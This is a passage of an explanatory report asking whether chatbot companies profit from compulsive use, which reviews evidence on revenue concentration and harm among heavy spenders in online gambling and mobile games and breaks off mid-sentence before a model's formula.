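# Do chatbot companies profit from compulsive use? Revenue concentration among heavy users

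## What is revenue concentration, and why might it matter for chatbots?

Revenue concentration is the degree to which a small share of a business's customers supplies a large share of its revenue. Gambling is the best-known case. Operators get most of their money from a minority of gamblers, and gambling seriously harms many of them. Some mobile games also depend on a few very large spenders. Such businesses have a reason to keep their biggest spenders paying, even when those customers would be better off stopping.

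Chatbots are a newer business, but a large one. OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. People ask chatbots for code, recipes and homework help. Some also turn to them for friendship or romance, and some of those people write that they cannot stop. If chatbot companies earn more from such users than from everyone else, they have a reason, similar to a casino's, to ignore the problem or make it worse. Whether they earn more from these users depends on who the heaviest users are, how they pay and how much it costs to serve them.

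### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the top share, the percentage of revenue (or of use) that comes from the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of customers. Suppose an app has ten customers. In one month, six spend $1 each, two spend $2 each, one spends $10 and one spends $80, for a total of $100. The top 10% is the one customer who spends $80, or 80% of the revenue. The top 20% also includes the customer who spends $10, which brings the share to 90%.

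A top share ignores how spending varies among the customers below the cut-off, while the Gini coefficient uses every customer's spending. It is 0 when all customers spend the same amount and close to 1 when one customer does all the spending. The calculation starts by ranking customers from the lowest spender to the highest and keeping a running total of their spending.

| Customers counted, lowest spender first | Their share of revenue | Their share if everyone spent $10 |
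|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 20% |
| 3 | 3% | 30% |
| 4 | 4% | 40% |
| 5 | 5% | 50% |
| 6 | 6% | 60% |
| 7 | 8% | 70% |
| 8 | 10% | 80% |
| 9 | 20% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

On a graph, the right-hand column makes a straight diagonal and the middle column makes a curve that sags below it (economists call it the Lorenz curve). The Gini coefficient is the area between the two lines, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. With both axes running from 0 to 1, the area under the diagonal is 0.5. The area under the curve comes from ten strips, each 0.1 wide and as high as the average of the running totals at its two edges:

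0.1 × (0.005 + 0.015 + 0.025 + 0.035 + 0.045 + 0.055 + 0.07 + 0.09 + 0.15 + 0.60) = 0.109

Gini coefficient = (0.5 − 0.109) / 0.5 = 0.78

Both measures depend heavily on the analyst's choices, such as whom to count as a customer. If the same app also has 90 users who pay nothing, and the analyst includes them, the top 1% now supply 80% of revenue and the Gini coefficient rises to 0.98, though nobody has spent more. This matters for chatbots because they have many free users.

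The top buyers' share of sales also depends on the length of the period measured. Sharp, Romaniuk and Graham (2019), in *Marketing's 60/20 Pareto Law*, cite a study of 22 European grocery categories in which the top 20% of a brand's buyers typically supplied 40% of sales over a quarter, 50% over a year and 60% over five years. A longer period includes more people who bought once and left, so the regulars' spending is larger relative to the average buyer's. Deng, Lesch and Clark (2021), in *Pareto Distributions in Online Casino Gambling*, found the same rise in an online casino's accounts and tested this explanation by following only the people who had gambled in the first month. Among them, the top share barely changed. So two top shares are comparable only if they cover the same length of time and the same kind of customer.

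### Heavy use and compulsive use

Heavy use is use far above the average in time, messages or money, whether or not it does harm. Use is compulsive when a person wants to cut back and cannot, or continues despite being harmed by it.

Heavy chatbot use is not always compulsive. A programmer might pay for an expensive plan and have a chatbot write and test code from nine to six, then stop for the evening. Another person might stay up every night with a companion chatbot, meaning one for friendship, romance or role-play rather than for tasks. This person is exhausted at work, wants to stop, and has deleted and reinstalled the app several times. Only the companion user's use is compulsive, though the programmer may well send more messages and cost more to serve.

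Some real users describe the same pattern as the invented companion user. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts about Character.AI, a popular companion app, by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Sixty posts expressed frustration at the writer's own use, often at being unable to stop, and fifteen described quitting and going back. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Another asked whether spending a lot of time on the app was really bad if it brought joy. The answer depends on whether the use causes distress or damage rather than on the hours spent. Some users are distressed about who they are becoming. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes one who wrote of having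 "turned against the person I want to be".

Namvarpour and colleagues found their posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit". Their counts therefore describe how users experience compulsive use, but can't be used to estimate how common it is among Character.AI's users.

Researchers have no agreed definition of chatbot addiction. The nearest official diagnosis is gaming disorder, in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. It requires that a person has impaired control over gaming, increasingly puts it ahead of other activities, and continues despite negative consequences, typically over twelve months. Many studies instead use six components that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed for behavioural addictions: salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse.

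Some of those components distinguish the two people better than others. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, coded 334 Reddit entries by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 109 showed salience, 63 conflict and 45 relapse. Salience would also fit a programmer absorbed in a project, whereas conflict and relapse fit much less easily, so a survey that relied on salience would include many enthusiasts. Critics whom Shen and colleagues cite doubt that chatbot addiction is a sound category at all, because there is little evidence of impaired lives. The definition of compulsive use above requires no diagnosis, so it does not depend on settling that dispute.

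Identifying compulsive use requires some knowledge of what the user wants, which a log of hours and messages does not contain. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a dashboard where the company asks users of its chatbot, Claude, what they want. They can review their habits, set quiet hours and schedule reminders to take a break, though they can dismiss the reminders. Someone who sets quiet hours and overrides them night after night shows a conflict between what they want and what they do that isn't visible in total hours.

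A vulnerable user is someone whose age, mental health, isolation or other circumstances make them more likely than most to develop compulsive use or be harmed by it. Such a person may still use a chatbot lightly and come to no harm.

### "Whales", from casinos to games

"Whale" is industry slang for a customer who spends many times the average. The word began in casinos, where it meant a high roller. According to Game Rant, casino operators went "whale hunting", trying to persuade big gamblers to play regularly. It says players of gacha games, in which people pay for random draws of characters or items, took up the word in the 2010s. Kotaku calls it one of the games industry's most cynical words, pointing out that a Las Vegas high roller, unlike a big spender on games, might at least win something and gets free rooms and meals.

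The term "whale" no longer refers only to big spenders. Some casual games earn mainly from advertising, and AList Daily reports that their makers may define whales by the number of sessions and the time spent in the app. A person can be among the most valuable customers of such a game without paying anything. The same could be true of a chatbot that carries advertisements.

### How chatbots earn money

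Chatbot companies make money in four main ways. A flat subscription has a monthly price that does not depend on use; ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan, Go, launched in the United States at $8 a month. Metered pricing rises with use, as when a developer pays for each request or a companion app sells credits. Advertisers pay to reach users, mostly those on free or cheap plans. Businesses sign contracts for their staff. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists all four, while Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out advertising and says the company earns its revenue from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions.

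Whoever pays, the company must buy computing to produce each answer, and this inference cost grows with use. OpenAI cites the cost of running its free and Go plans as a reason for showing advertisements on them. One more spin of a slot machine costs a casino almost nothing, so the casino can welcome heavy use in a way that a chatbot company that charges a fixed price may not.

Pricing also determines whether heavier use brings in more revenue. If the ten customers above moved to a flat $10 subscription, the Gini coefficient of revenue would fall from 0.78 to 0, while their hours of use could stay as unequal as before. University of the People's *Did Netflix Break the 80/20 Rule?* (2019) gives the example of a film buff who once bought several DVDs a month and a person who bought one every few months, who both came to pay Netflix the same $10.99. A chatbot company can therefore have highly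 concentrated use but little concentration of revenue, or the reverse.

### The argument in five premises

The worry that chatbot companies profit from compulsive use is an argument with five premises, and each needs its own evidence.

1. A few people account for much of the revenue, or much of the use.
2. Those people are disproportionately vulnerable, or use the chatbot compulsively.
3. Their extra use brings the company extra profit.
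4. The company can increase that use.
5. Cost, competition, reputation and law do not cancel the incentive.

Concentration is the easiest of these to measure, at least for someone with access to the company's accounts. It determines how large the problem is. If compulsive users supplied 2% of a company's profit, the company might still have a reason to keep them, but it could afford to lose them.

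To show that the top customers are disproportionately vulnerable, researchers need to compare the rate of harm among the heaviest users with the rate among the lightest, because both groups will include a few people who are harmed. Gambling researchers have argued over whether the rate is higher at the top. Deng and colleagues describe the opposing view as one of "wealthy and healthy" high rollers, who spend a lot because they have a lot. The chatbot equivalent is a programmer who pays for an expensive plan.

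Profit can be more or less concentrated among top customers than revenue is. McCarthy and Winer (2019), in *The Pareto rule in marketing revisited*, report preliminary results in which the profits of ordinary companies were much more concentrated in their top customers than sales were. Inference cost could make chatbot profits less concentrated in heavy users than revenue, since the heaviest subscriber on a flat plan pays no more than anyone else and costs the most to serve. The calculation is different under metered pricing or advertising, where revenue can rise with use.

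The argument also depends on whether the company can influence how much people use its chatbot. Design seems to have some influence. The users in Shen and colleagues' study tied their dependence to features such as customisation and constant agreement. The paper opens with a message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to people deleting their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared". The message is plainly an attempt to keep users, but how many it keeps is a separate question. Some people may talk to a chatbot all night because they are lonely, and would do so whatever its maker did. The argument does not require anyone at the company to want compulsive use, only that choices made to increase use in general can also increase compulsive use.

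The last premise is that some pressures discourage companies from maximising use. Anthropic argues that advertisements would create an incentive to maximise the time people spend with Claude, and that the most useful conversation may be a short one. OpenAI does carry advertisements, but before introducing them it promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Both statements suggest that companies' concern for their reputation has some influence, though a promise is weaker evidence than a measurement. Character.AI went further in November 2025, when it began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s, which probably reduced use.

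### Why concentration proves so little

A high top share is some evidence that a product is addictive, but not proof. In a 2019 study of gambling cited by Deng and colleagues, Fiedler and colleagues argue that concentration indicates how addictive a gambling product is. Consistent with this, cigarettes had the highest top share among 22 kinds of American grocery product in a 2017 study that Sharp and colleagues summarise.

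Nearly every market has heavy buyers. McCarthy and Winer examined card payments to 339 publicly traded companies outside packaged goods and found that the top 20% of customers supplied 67% of sales on average (59% for subscription businesses and 68% for the rest). In Sharp and colleagues' work on consumer brands, the top 20% supplied an average of 59%, ranging from 44% for hair conditioner to 68% for dog food.

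Heavy buyers also change from year to year. Sharp and colleagues found that half of a brand's heaviest 20% of buyers drop out of that group the following year, even when the brand's sales are steady. Some buyers rank near the top because they had an unusual year, and a chatbot's heaviest buyers will include people who were finishing a thesis or building an app. A top share of 80% at a chatbot company would be higher than in most of these markets, but it could come entirely from software firms.

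## How much gambling revenue comes from the heaviest gamblers, and are they the ones harmed?

Online gambling is a good test of the argument's first two premises, that a few customers supply much of the revenue and that those customers are disproportionately vulnerable or compulsive. Operators record every bet, and a few have shared these records with researchers. An operator's revenue equals its customers' combined net losses.

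### A year of British accounts

The fullest records come from Britain. *Patterns of Play Technical Report 2* (Forrest and McHale, 2022) analysed transactions at seven operators from July 2018 to June 2019. The researchers, not the companies, chose about 20,000 accounts from each operator. They oversampled frequent gamblers, who are a small part of the customer base, then weighted the results so that the 139,152 accounts represented all 10.2 million at the seven firms. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) puts those firms' share at 85.5% of Britain's online betting market and 37.5% of its market for online slots, casino games and bingo.

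| Product | Revenue from the very heaviest customers | Revenue from the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Betting | Top 1%: more than a third | 89.0% |
| Slots | Top 1%: 40.7% | 90.4% |
| Virtual casino games | Top 0.5%: 49.6% | 93.7% |
| Bingo | Top 0.5%: 26.5% | 82.8% |

For all four products, the top 20%'s share of revenue is well above the 67% that McCarthy and Winer found at ordinary companies. Across all products combined, the top 10% supplied 79% of revenue and the top 5% just over two-thirds, according to Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers*, a trade-press summary of the 2024 paper.

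Most customers lose little. Over the year, 84.5% of betting accounts finished ahead or lost less than £200. The lighter half of bettors supplied 2.7% of revenue. The top 1% of slots players, however, lost an average of £10,491.

Customers who win make it harder to calculate how much revenue comes from the heaviest gamblers. If a casino's losing customers lose $120, $100 of it from the top 20%, and its winning customers take away $30, the casino keeps $90, and the top 20% appear to supply 111% of its revenue. Deng and colleagues, who give this example, count every winner as having spent nothing. Forrest and McHale object that this leaves out heavy gamblers who had a lucky year, whom the casino wants back. They instead rank customers by the amount staked, then add up what each group lost after winnings.

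Their ranking also shows that the heaviest bettors are not always the most profitable. About 0.01% of bettors, or 815 accounts, placed 10% of all the money staked. Forrest and McHale found that the 1% of stakes from the very heaviest accounts yielded only 0.01% of betting revenue. These bettors were skilled or well informed enough to break even, so a bookmaker has little reason to keep them as customers.

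### One month, one firm and six countries

Deng and colleagues analyzed a year of records from about 30,900 accounts at the online casino run by British Columbia's provincial lottery. The 20% of accounts that lost the most made up 81% of all losses in the first month and 90% over the whole year. The 1% that lost the most made up 24% in the first month and 30% over the year.

*Differences in online gambling expenditure* (Auer and Griffiths, 2026), the largest recent study, analysed 926,086 players at 15 gambling websites in six countries. It covers only October 2025, so the large gap between monthly and yearly figures matters when reading its results.

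| Country | Top 20%'s share of money bet | Top 20%'s share of deposits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 95% | 90% |
| Canada (Ontario) | 94% | 90% |
| Spain | 91% | 79% |
| Great Britain | 88% | 79% |
| Germany | 86% | 73% |
| Netherlands | 79% | 71% |

Neither column measures revenue. The first probably overstates how much operators depend on heavy gamblers, since the heaviest bettors in the British records won back more of each pound they staked. Losses would have been a better measure, but a few very large wins in the American data, the largest €11 million, made the losses impossible to interpret. Auer and Griffiths suggest that monthly deposit caps explain the lower figures in Germany and the Netherlands. Caps do reduce the highest spending more or less by definition, but the 15 sites were not a random sample and may differ in other ways. The study did not measure harm.

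Some firms have depended on a much smaller group. The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, gathered data on VIP schemes, in which operators give heavy gamblers bonuses and personal attention. One firm took 83% of its deposits from 2% of its customers. VIP schemes are also evidence that companies know who their heaviest spenders are and work to keep them, whether or not gambling is harming them.

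British operators have since reduced this dependence. Auer and Griffiths cite a 2023 speech in which the Commission's Andrew Rhodes said one large operator had cut the share of its income from "high-spending customers", a term he did not define, from 19% to 5% in three years. Operators' revenue fell by about 16% even though they had more active accounts and took more bets. Rhodes attributed the fall to operators moving away from riskier stakes and losses and, if he is right, light gamblers did not make up for the lost revenue.

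### Harm among the heaviest gamblers

The British records don't show who had a gambling problem. Deng and colleagues used self-exclusion as a substitute. Gamblers in British Columbia can ask the operator to bar them for between six months and three years, and doing so suggests that they want to stop but don't trust themselves to. Of the fifth of customers who lost the most, 16.3% had self-excluded at some time since opening their account, compared with 5.9% of the rest.

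The heaviest gamblers were nearly three times as likely as lighter gamblers to have self-excluded, meaning they had asked to be banned from gambling. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are merely rich people enjoying themselves. But about 84% of them had never self-excluded, and lighter gamblers made up 59% of the people who had.

Self-exclusion is a rough marker of problem gambling. About three-quarters of people who self-exclude meet the criteria for disordered gambling on a questionnaire, and many problem gamblers never self-exclude. The records also did not distinguish bans taken during the year from earlier ones. A ban halfway through the year would have reduced a person's losses and might have moved them out of the top fifth. This could make the link look weaker than it is.

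In an earlier study summarised by Deng and colleagues, Tom, LaPlante and Shaffer (2014) asked customers of the European operator bwin about gambling problems. Among the heaviest spenders, 53% screened positive for disordered gambling, compared with 26% of the other respondents. But only 2% of invited customers took part, and 26% is so high a rate for people outside the heaviest-spending group that the respondents were surely unusual.

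Better evidence comes from a follow-up survey of some of the British account-holders. Forrest and McHale report that those who had spent more in 2018–19 were at greater risk of being problem gamblers in 2021 and were more likely to say that they had ever had a problem with gambling. The spending figures came from the operators' records, so this result does not depend on gamblers remembering their losses.

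*Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review by Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow (2023), describes a Finnish survey in which 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending. By the survey's measure, 29% of these heaviest spenders were problem gamblers, compared with 2.8% of gamblers in general. The heaviest spenders were therefore about ten times as likely to have a gambling problem, though most of them did not have one.

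The same survey shows that many people are harmed without spending enormous sums, since 54% of the Finnish problem gamblers were outside the top 4.2% of spenders. Someone on a low income can get into serious trouble by losing an amount that is trivial to a casino, so the casino has much less reason to want them to keep gambling.

### How much revenue comes from problem gamblers

Researchers usually identify problem gamblers with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). Its nine questions include whether a person has bet more than they could afford to lose, gone back to try to win back lost money, or felt guilty about gambling. Each answer scores from 0 (never) to 3 (almost always). A total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling, and 3 to 7 indicates moderate risk. Many studies of revenue combine the two groups because the higher one is so small, so their "problem gamblers" include people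 at moderate risk.

*Gambling Spending and Its Concentration on Problem Gamblers* (Fiedler, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) took this approach with surveys from France, Québec and Germany. The German survey used psychiatric criteria instead of the PGSI, with a similar cut-off.

| Place | Problem gamblers as a share of gamblers | Their share of spending | Gini coefficient, all gamblers | Gini coefficient, non-problem gamblers only |
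|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.8% | 40.2% | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| Québec | 2.7% | 30.6% | 0.802 | 0.745 |
| Germany | 4.6% | 32.0% | 0.879 | 0.864 |

These shares matter a great deal to operators. If problem gamblers had spent only as much on average as everyone else, total spending would have been about 37% lower in France and about 29% lower in Québec and Germany.

The share of spending that comes from problem gamblers varies widely by type of game. In Québec, they supplied 76.3% of the money spent on slot machines and 10.5% of the money spent on lotteries. For sports betting, their share was 16.0% in Québec and 58.5% in France, a gap that probably reflects the size of the samples as much as differences between the two countries. Only 38 people in the Québec survey scored 8 or more, and they accounted for almost a fifth of all reported spending.

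Such figures can be unstable. In *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*, Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2022) surveyed people in Britain who bet on sports at least once a month about two three-month periods, one just before the pandemic and one in late 2020. The proportion scoring 3 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) hardly changed, from 13.1% to 14.1%, but this group's share of spending rose from 28.5% to 43.5%.

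For online betting on horses and dogs, the same group's share rose from 8.6%, less than their share of the bettors, to 34.4%. A few very large answers can cause a jump like this. In online horse and dog betting and online casino games, at least one person reported spending £100,000 or more in three months. Wardle and colleagues kept these answers because some gamblers do spend that much, and most of their results were broadly similar without them, the exception being online horse and dog betting in the second period.

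Their figures for online casino games were much steadier. People scoring 3 or more made up a little over a third of players and accounted for 93% of spending in one period and 90% in the other. Everyone in the sample was a regular sports bettor, so this may not hold for casino players in general. Kesaite and colleagues do report a similar figure, over 70%, from the bwin study. That study used the operator's spending records but had the very low response rate described above.

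A much-repeated estimate from Connecticut attributes 51% of sports-betting revenue to problem gamblers, who are about 2% of the state's adults. Comparing those two numbers is somewhat misleading because only 10% of adults in the state reported betting on sports, according to *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers*, an online article about the study. If every problem gambler bet on sports, they would be about 20% of sports bettors, still far less than their 51% share of revenue. But any survey of this kind is likely to include few problem gamblers who bet on sports, so the 51% could easily be far off. The article's suggestion that more than 90% of the revenue might come from people with some level of gambling problem is speculation.

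Operators could answer much of these questions. Wardle and colleagues note that the Gambling Commission has asked companies to estimate how much of their revenue comes from people with gambling problems, but treats the answers as confidential.

### Can people report what they spend?

Most of the surveys above, though not the bwin study or the British follow-up, rely on gamblers' own accounts of their spending, which are inaccurate. Forrest and McHale describe a study in which researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site to estimate their last thirty days of betting, then checked the answers against the site's records. Only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. In another Australian survey, which Fiedler and colleagues cite, slot-machine players reported 2.9% of their actual losses.

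People sometimes overstate their losses. In a Canadian study, gamblers' answers implied losses 2.1 times the true total, perhaps because some gave the amount they had staked. On a game that pays back 95% of stakes, a person who keeps rebetting the same money will stake twenty times what they lose. Wardle and colleagues think most people answered their question with the amount staked.

Misreported losses distort survey estimates of problem gamblers' share of revenue only if problem gamblers misreport by a different proportion than other gamblers do. If everyone reported a tenth of their losses, the estimated share would still be right. Problem gamblers might hide more of their losses out of shame, or remember them better because the losses hurt. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so under-reporting alone doesn't make the survey figures a lower limit.

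### Does problem gambling cause the concentration?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that gambling revenue is concentrated at least partly because problem gamblers spend extreme amounts. They compared twelve combinations of game and place, such as lotteries in France and slot machines in Québec. Spending was more concentrated where problem gamblers supplied more of the revenue (a correlation of 0.73 with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality). They found no such link with the number of problem gamblers among the players. They propose that regulators use the Gini coefficient as a warning sign.

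The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of it is arithmetic, because any small group that spends many times the average will raise both the Gini coefficient and its own share of revenue, whatever its reasons for spending. The correlation also wasn't statistically significant in either France or Québec taken separately.

The last column of the table above shows the Gini coefficient with every problem gambler removed. The coefficient falls only slightly, and in Germany it barely changes, so spending among people without gambling problems is nearly as unequal as spending among all gamblers. Problem gambling adds to the concentration, but most of the concentration would remain without it.

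Alcohol is plainly addictive, yet the heaviest-drinking 20% of Canadians account for about 72% of consumption, which is not far from the top share at an ordinary company. Fiedler and colleagues argue that the body limits how much a person can drink but not how much they can bet. This is plausible, but it means that we cannot use top shares to compare how addictive two very different products are.

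Causation could also run from spending to harm. Several PGSI questions are partly about money, including those on betting more than one can afford, needing to bet larger amounts and borrowing to gamble. People who lose a lot will therefore tend to score higher, so some of the link between spending and problem gambling comes from the questionnaire itself. The questionnaire doesn't account for the whole link, because a millionaire can lose £20,000 and score zero, and self-exclusion, which the PGSI does not cover, has a similar link to spending.

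Whether a gambling problem led to the losses or the reverse matters less for the company's incentive. If people in trouble supply a third of its revenue, it stands to lose that money when they stop.

### Are the heaviest gamblers rich?

Some of the heaviest gamblers are harmed. Hing, Russell and colleagues (2022) asked 722 regular sports and race bettors in Australia to log their betting every day or two, to avoid relying on long-term recall. They found that the higher spenders had higher disposable incomes.

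The British records show a similar pattern for betting. Forrest and McHale found that 21.9% of the bettors who lost more than £2,000 in the year lived in the most deprived fifth of areas. An even spread would give 20%, so heavy losers at betting were hardly more likely than anyone else to live in a poor area.

The pattern was different for slots, casino games and bingo. Of those who lost between £2,000 and £5,000, 30.4% lived in the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with 22.9% of those who lost more than £5,000. This may be because few people in poor areas have the money or credit to lose the very largest amounts, while people can lose a few thousand pounds even when they can't afford to.

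A person's neighbourhood is a weak guide to their finances. Even in the most deprived tenth of areas in England, official statistics class only a third of households as short of income. Living in a prosperous area does not make a £5,000 loss affordable either, since that was about a sixth of the median UK household's disposable income at the time (£29,400).

Income differences also seem too small to explain spending at the very top. In Canadian figures that Fiedler and colleagues cite, the richest fifth of households spent $536 a year on gambling, less than twice the $296 that the poorest fifth spent. The top 1% of British slots players lost more than £10,000 on average, which must reflect something besides income, whether enthusiasm or compulsion.

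Some people lose large sums while already in debt. *Gambling among indebted individuals*, a study of bank records, found that the top 5% of indebted gamblers had lost an average of €77,422 in a year. Because the researchers selected people in debt, the study can't show how many heavy gamblers are in debt. But it does show that people who lose large sums don't necessarily have large incomes.

### What follows for the first two premises

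Premise 1 is true of online gambling, judging by the operators' own records. Premise 2 is true in the sense that matters for the argument, because signs of harm are between two and ten times as common among the heaviest gamblers as among the people they were compared with. Apart from the bwin survey, which had a 2% response rate, the evidence suggests that most of the heaviest gamblers do not have a gambling problem.

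Problem gamblers' share of revenue is less certain. Estimates from the broad surveys range from about a fifth to two-fifths, with much higher figures for slots and casino games. Even a fifth would give an operator a strong financial reason to keep these customers.

Concentrated revenue doesn't imply that the heaviest spenders are harmed, since gambling revenue would be almost as concentrated without problem gamblers. To test whether chatbots' heaviest spenders are harmed, researchers would need to match a company's spending records with what the same users say about their lives, as the British follow-up survey did for gamblers.

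## Are the biggest spenders in mobile games vulnerable, or only keen and well off?

Most mobile games are free to download and earn money by selling things inside the game, such as stronger characters or new costumes. Players usually can't win money, so games are a closer comparison for chatbots than casinos are. The heaviest spenders on games do not appear to be richer than other paying players, and are more likely to have a gambling or gaming problem. But the evidence that they come to harm is weaker than it is for gambling.

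### Four patterns of spending

The largest set of records comes from *The Many Faces of Monetisation* (2023), in which Zendle, Flick and colleagues analysed $4.7 billion that 69 million players spent on 2,873 mobile games over 624 days, from August 2020 to April 2022. They sorted the games into four types by how unequally the paying players spent. Three of the names refer to the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that 20% of customers supply 80% of revenue. The last column of the table comes from Games Globally's *Mobile Game Monetization*, an online account of the same research.

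| Type of game | How spending is divided among payers | Average spent by each of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Everyone spends a similar amount | $19 |
| Sub-Pareto | Top 20% typically supply 62% of revenue | $138 |
| Quasi-Pareto | Top 20% supply nearly 80% | $660 |
| Hyper-Pareto | Top 1% supply about 38% | $1,700 |

Revenue in hyper-Pareto games is about as concentrated as in British online slots. Games that relied more on their top 1% also tended to take more money from each of them. Simulated casinos, where players buy chips they can't exchange for cash, were at the top of this scale. In the most extreme game, the top 1% spent an average of $66,285 each.

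Games Globally reports that more than 90% of spending went to the two more concentrated types of game, even though nearly half of the players made purchases in uniform and sub-Pareto games. Just under 12% of the games were hyper-Pareto, so this kind of dependence might look unusual if judged only by the number of games.

Digital products have no natural level of revenue concentration. These games all run on phones and sell items that cost almost nothing to copy, yet in some of them payers spend nearly equal amounts, while in others the top 1% of payers supply almost two-fifths of the revenue. Design must explain part of the difference, because a game that sells only a single $5 upgrade can't have a customer who spends $10,000, but a game that sells unlimited random draws can.

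Zendle and colleagues did not test the effect of particular features, so their figures can't show how much any one feature matters. Simulated casinos may also attract people who would spend heavily on any game. Genre alone is a poor guide to heavy spending, since the top 1% spent less than $10 each in one adventure game and more than $10,000 each in another.

In 2014 the app-marketing company Swrve announced that 0.15% of mobile gamers contributed half of all in-game revenue. This often-repeated figure makes spending look far more concentrated than Zendle and colleagues' figures do, but the two use different groups. Swrve's 0.15% is a share of all players, most of whom pay nothing, while Zendle and colleagues' top 1% is a share of payers. If 1.5% of a game's players pay, then 0.15% of players are the top 10% of payers. It would be unremarkable for that group to supply half the revenue, since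 the top 10% in British online gambling supplied 79%.

### Are the heaviest spenders rich, or do they have a gambling problem?

The records that Zendle and colleagues used contain nothing about players' incomes or health. The highest spender paid more than $2 million and was presumably either rich or using someone else's money. To learn about the incomes and health of other players, researchers have mostly had to rely on surveys.

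Many of these surveys are about loot boxes, which are paid random draws of virtual items. The gacha draws mentioned earlier are one kind, and at least one companion chatbot app sells cards in a similar way.

*Secondary analysis of loot box data* (Close, Spicer and colleagues, 2021) pooled publicly available survey data from 7,767 loot box buyers. The top 5%, who spent more than $100 a month, accounted for half of the spending. Heavier spenders tended to score higher for problem gambling, with a rank correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both measures put people in the same order. Among the 5,933 buyers who reported their earnings, the correlation between spending and earnings was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

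Spending does not rise with earnings in these data, as it should if the heaviest spenders were mostly well-off enthusiasts. But with a correlation of 0.34 between spending and problem gambling, many heavy spenders may have no gambling problem, and some problem gamblers may spend little on games. The correlation also covers buyers in general, so it does not give the rate of problem gambling among the top 5%.

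Income may still affect who buys loot boxes at all. PsyPost's *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* describes a survey in which buyers were more likely than other gamers to have an upper-middle-class income and also reported more depression and anxiety. A comfortable income might make someone more likely to buy loot boxes without making them one of the heaviest spenders.

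It is also unclear whether loot boxes lead people to gamble or mainly attract people who already do. Centre for Brain Health's *When gaming leads to gambling* describes a study that followed 126 people for six months. Those who spent more on loot boxes at the start were more likely to take up gambling later, even after the researchers allowed for other spending in games. This is some evidence that loot boxes lead to gambling, but the sample is small, and an impulsive person might have taken up both anyway.

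Everyone in Close and colleagues' data had chosen to answer a survey for gamers. People worried about their spending may have been more or less willing than others to take part. In *Heavy spenders in digital games*, Meschik, Hammer and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by surveying randomly selected school classes in Austria. They asked 2,308 pupils aged 10 to 19 about every kind of in-game purchase, and 818 had spent money in the past year. The top 10% of these payers, who had each spent at least €400, accounted for 61.4% of total spending.

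Of these heaviest spenders, 14.1% had a probable gaming disorder, compared with 4.2% of the other payers. Their families were no richer, judging by answers to questions about things such as cars and holidays. Heavy spending was still linked to symptoms of gaming disorder after Meschik and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and family wealth.

Yet about 86% of the heaviest spenders did not have a probable gaming disorder, and the pupils who did supplied only 10.3% of the money. If those pupils had spent the same on average as everyone else, total spending would have been about 5% lower. The same calculation for gambling gave falls of 29% to 37%, although those figures include people at moderate risk. On this evidence, game companies have much less to lose than casinos if customers with a disorder stop paying. In *Free-to-play video games carry heavy financial costs for a vulnerable minority*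 (Dolan, 2026), Meschik, who counsels families affected by problematic gaming, says that spending money on games is "not problematic per se".

The 10.3% estimate is fragile because it comes from 43 pupils, and the largest single answer in the survey, €12,000, was almost 9% of all reported spending. Heavy spenders also tend to under-report their spending more than others do. Adults have more money to lose than schoolchildren, so the figure for adults could be quite different.

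The same spending may affect one person more than another, so *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress* (Drummond, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two sets of survey data to compare each person's loot box spending with their disposable income. People who spent a larger share of their disposable income tended to be more distressed. In Scimex's *Some players are spending more on loot boxes than they can afford*, Drummond adds that fewer than 1% reported spending more than their disposable income.

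Measuring spending as a share of income can also mislead, because poorer people tend to be more distressed anyway and any given purchase takes up more of their income. Distress and the share of income spent on loot boxes could therefore be linked even if loot boxes did no harm.

### Why the heaviest spenders buy loot boxes

Game companies argue that players buy loot boxes because the contents help them in the game. A Dutch court accepted a version of this argument in 2022, when it ruled that the random packs in the football game FIFA 22 were not gambling. If the argument is right, the heaviest spenders are simply the keenest players.

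Amano and Simonov (2024), in *What Makes Players Pay?*, tested this with the complete records of 2.5 million players of a Japanese puzzle game. Players work through 173 stages using up to four characters from their collection. Rarer characters make it easier to win, and loot boxes are a quick way to get them. A box costs roughly $3 to $6, or players can buy one with coins earned in the game. Loot boxes brought in 96% of the game's revenue, and 1.5% of all players supplied 90% of it. Amano and Simonov compared this 1.5% with everyone else.

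The first test uses the fact that each box's contents are random. Someone who buys boxes to win should go back to playing after getting a good character. Ordinary players did this. Among those with weaker collections, a one-point improvement in the total rarity of their best four characters made them 8.8 percentage points less likely to open another box next. The equivalent drop for the heaviest spenders was 3.1 percentage points. Once the heaviest spenders had strong collections, a lucky draw made no detectable difference to whether they opened another box.

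Amano and Simonov then built a model of how players choose between playing a stage, opening one box, opening eleven and quitting for good. In the model, the immediate value of opening one box is:
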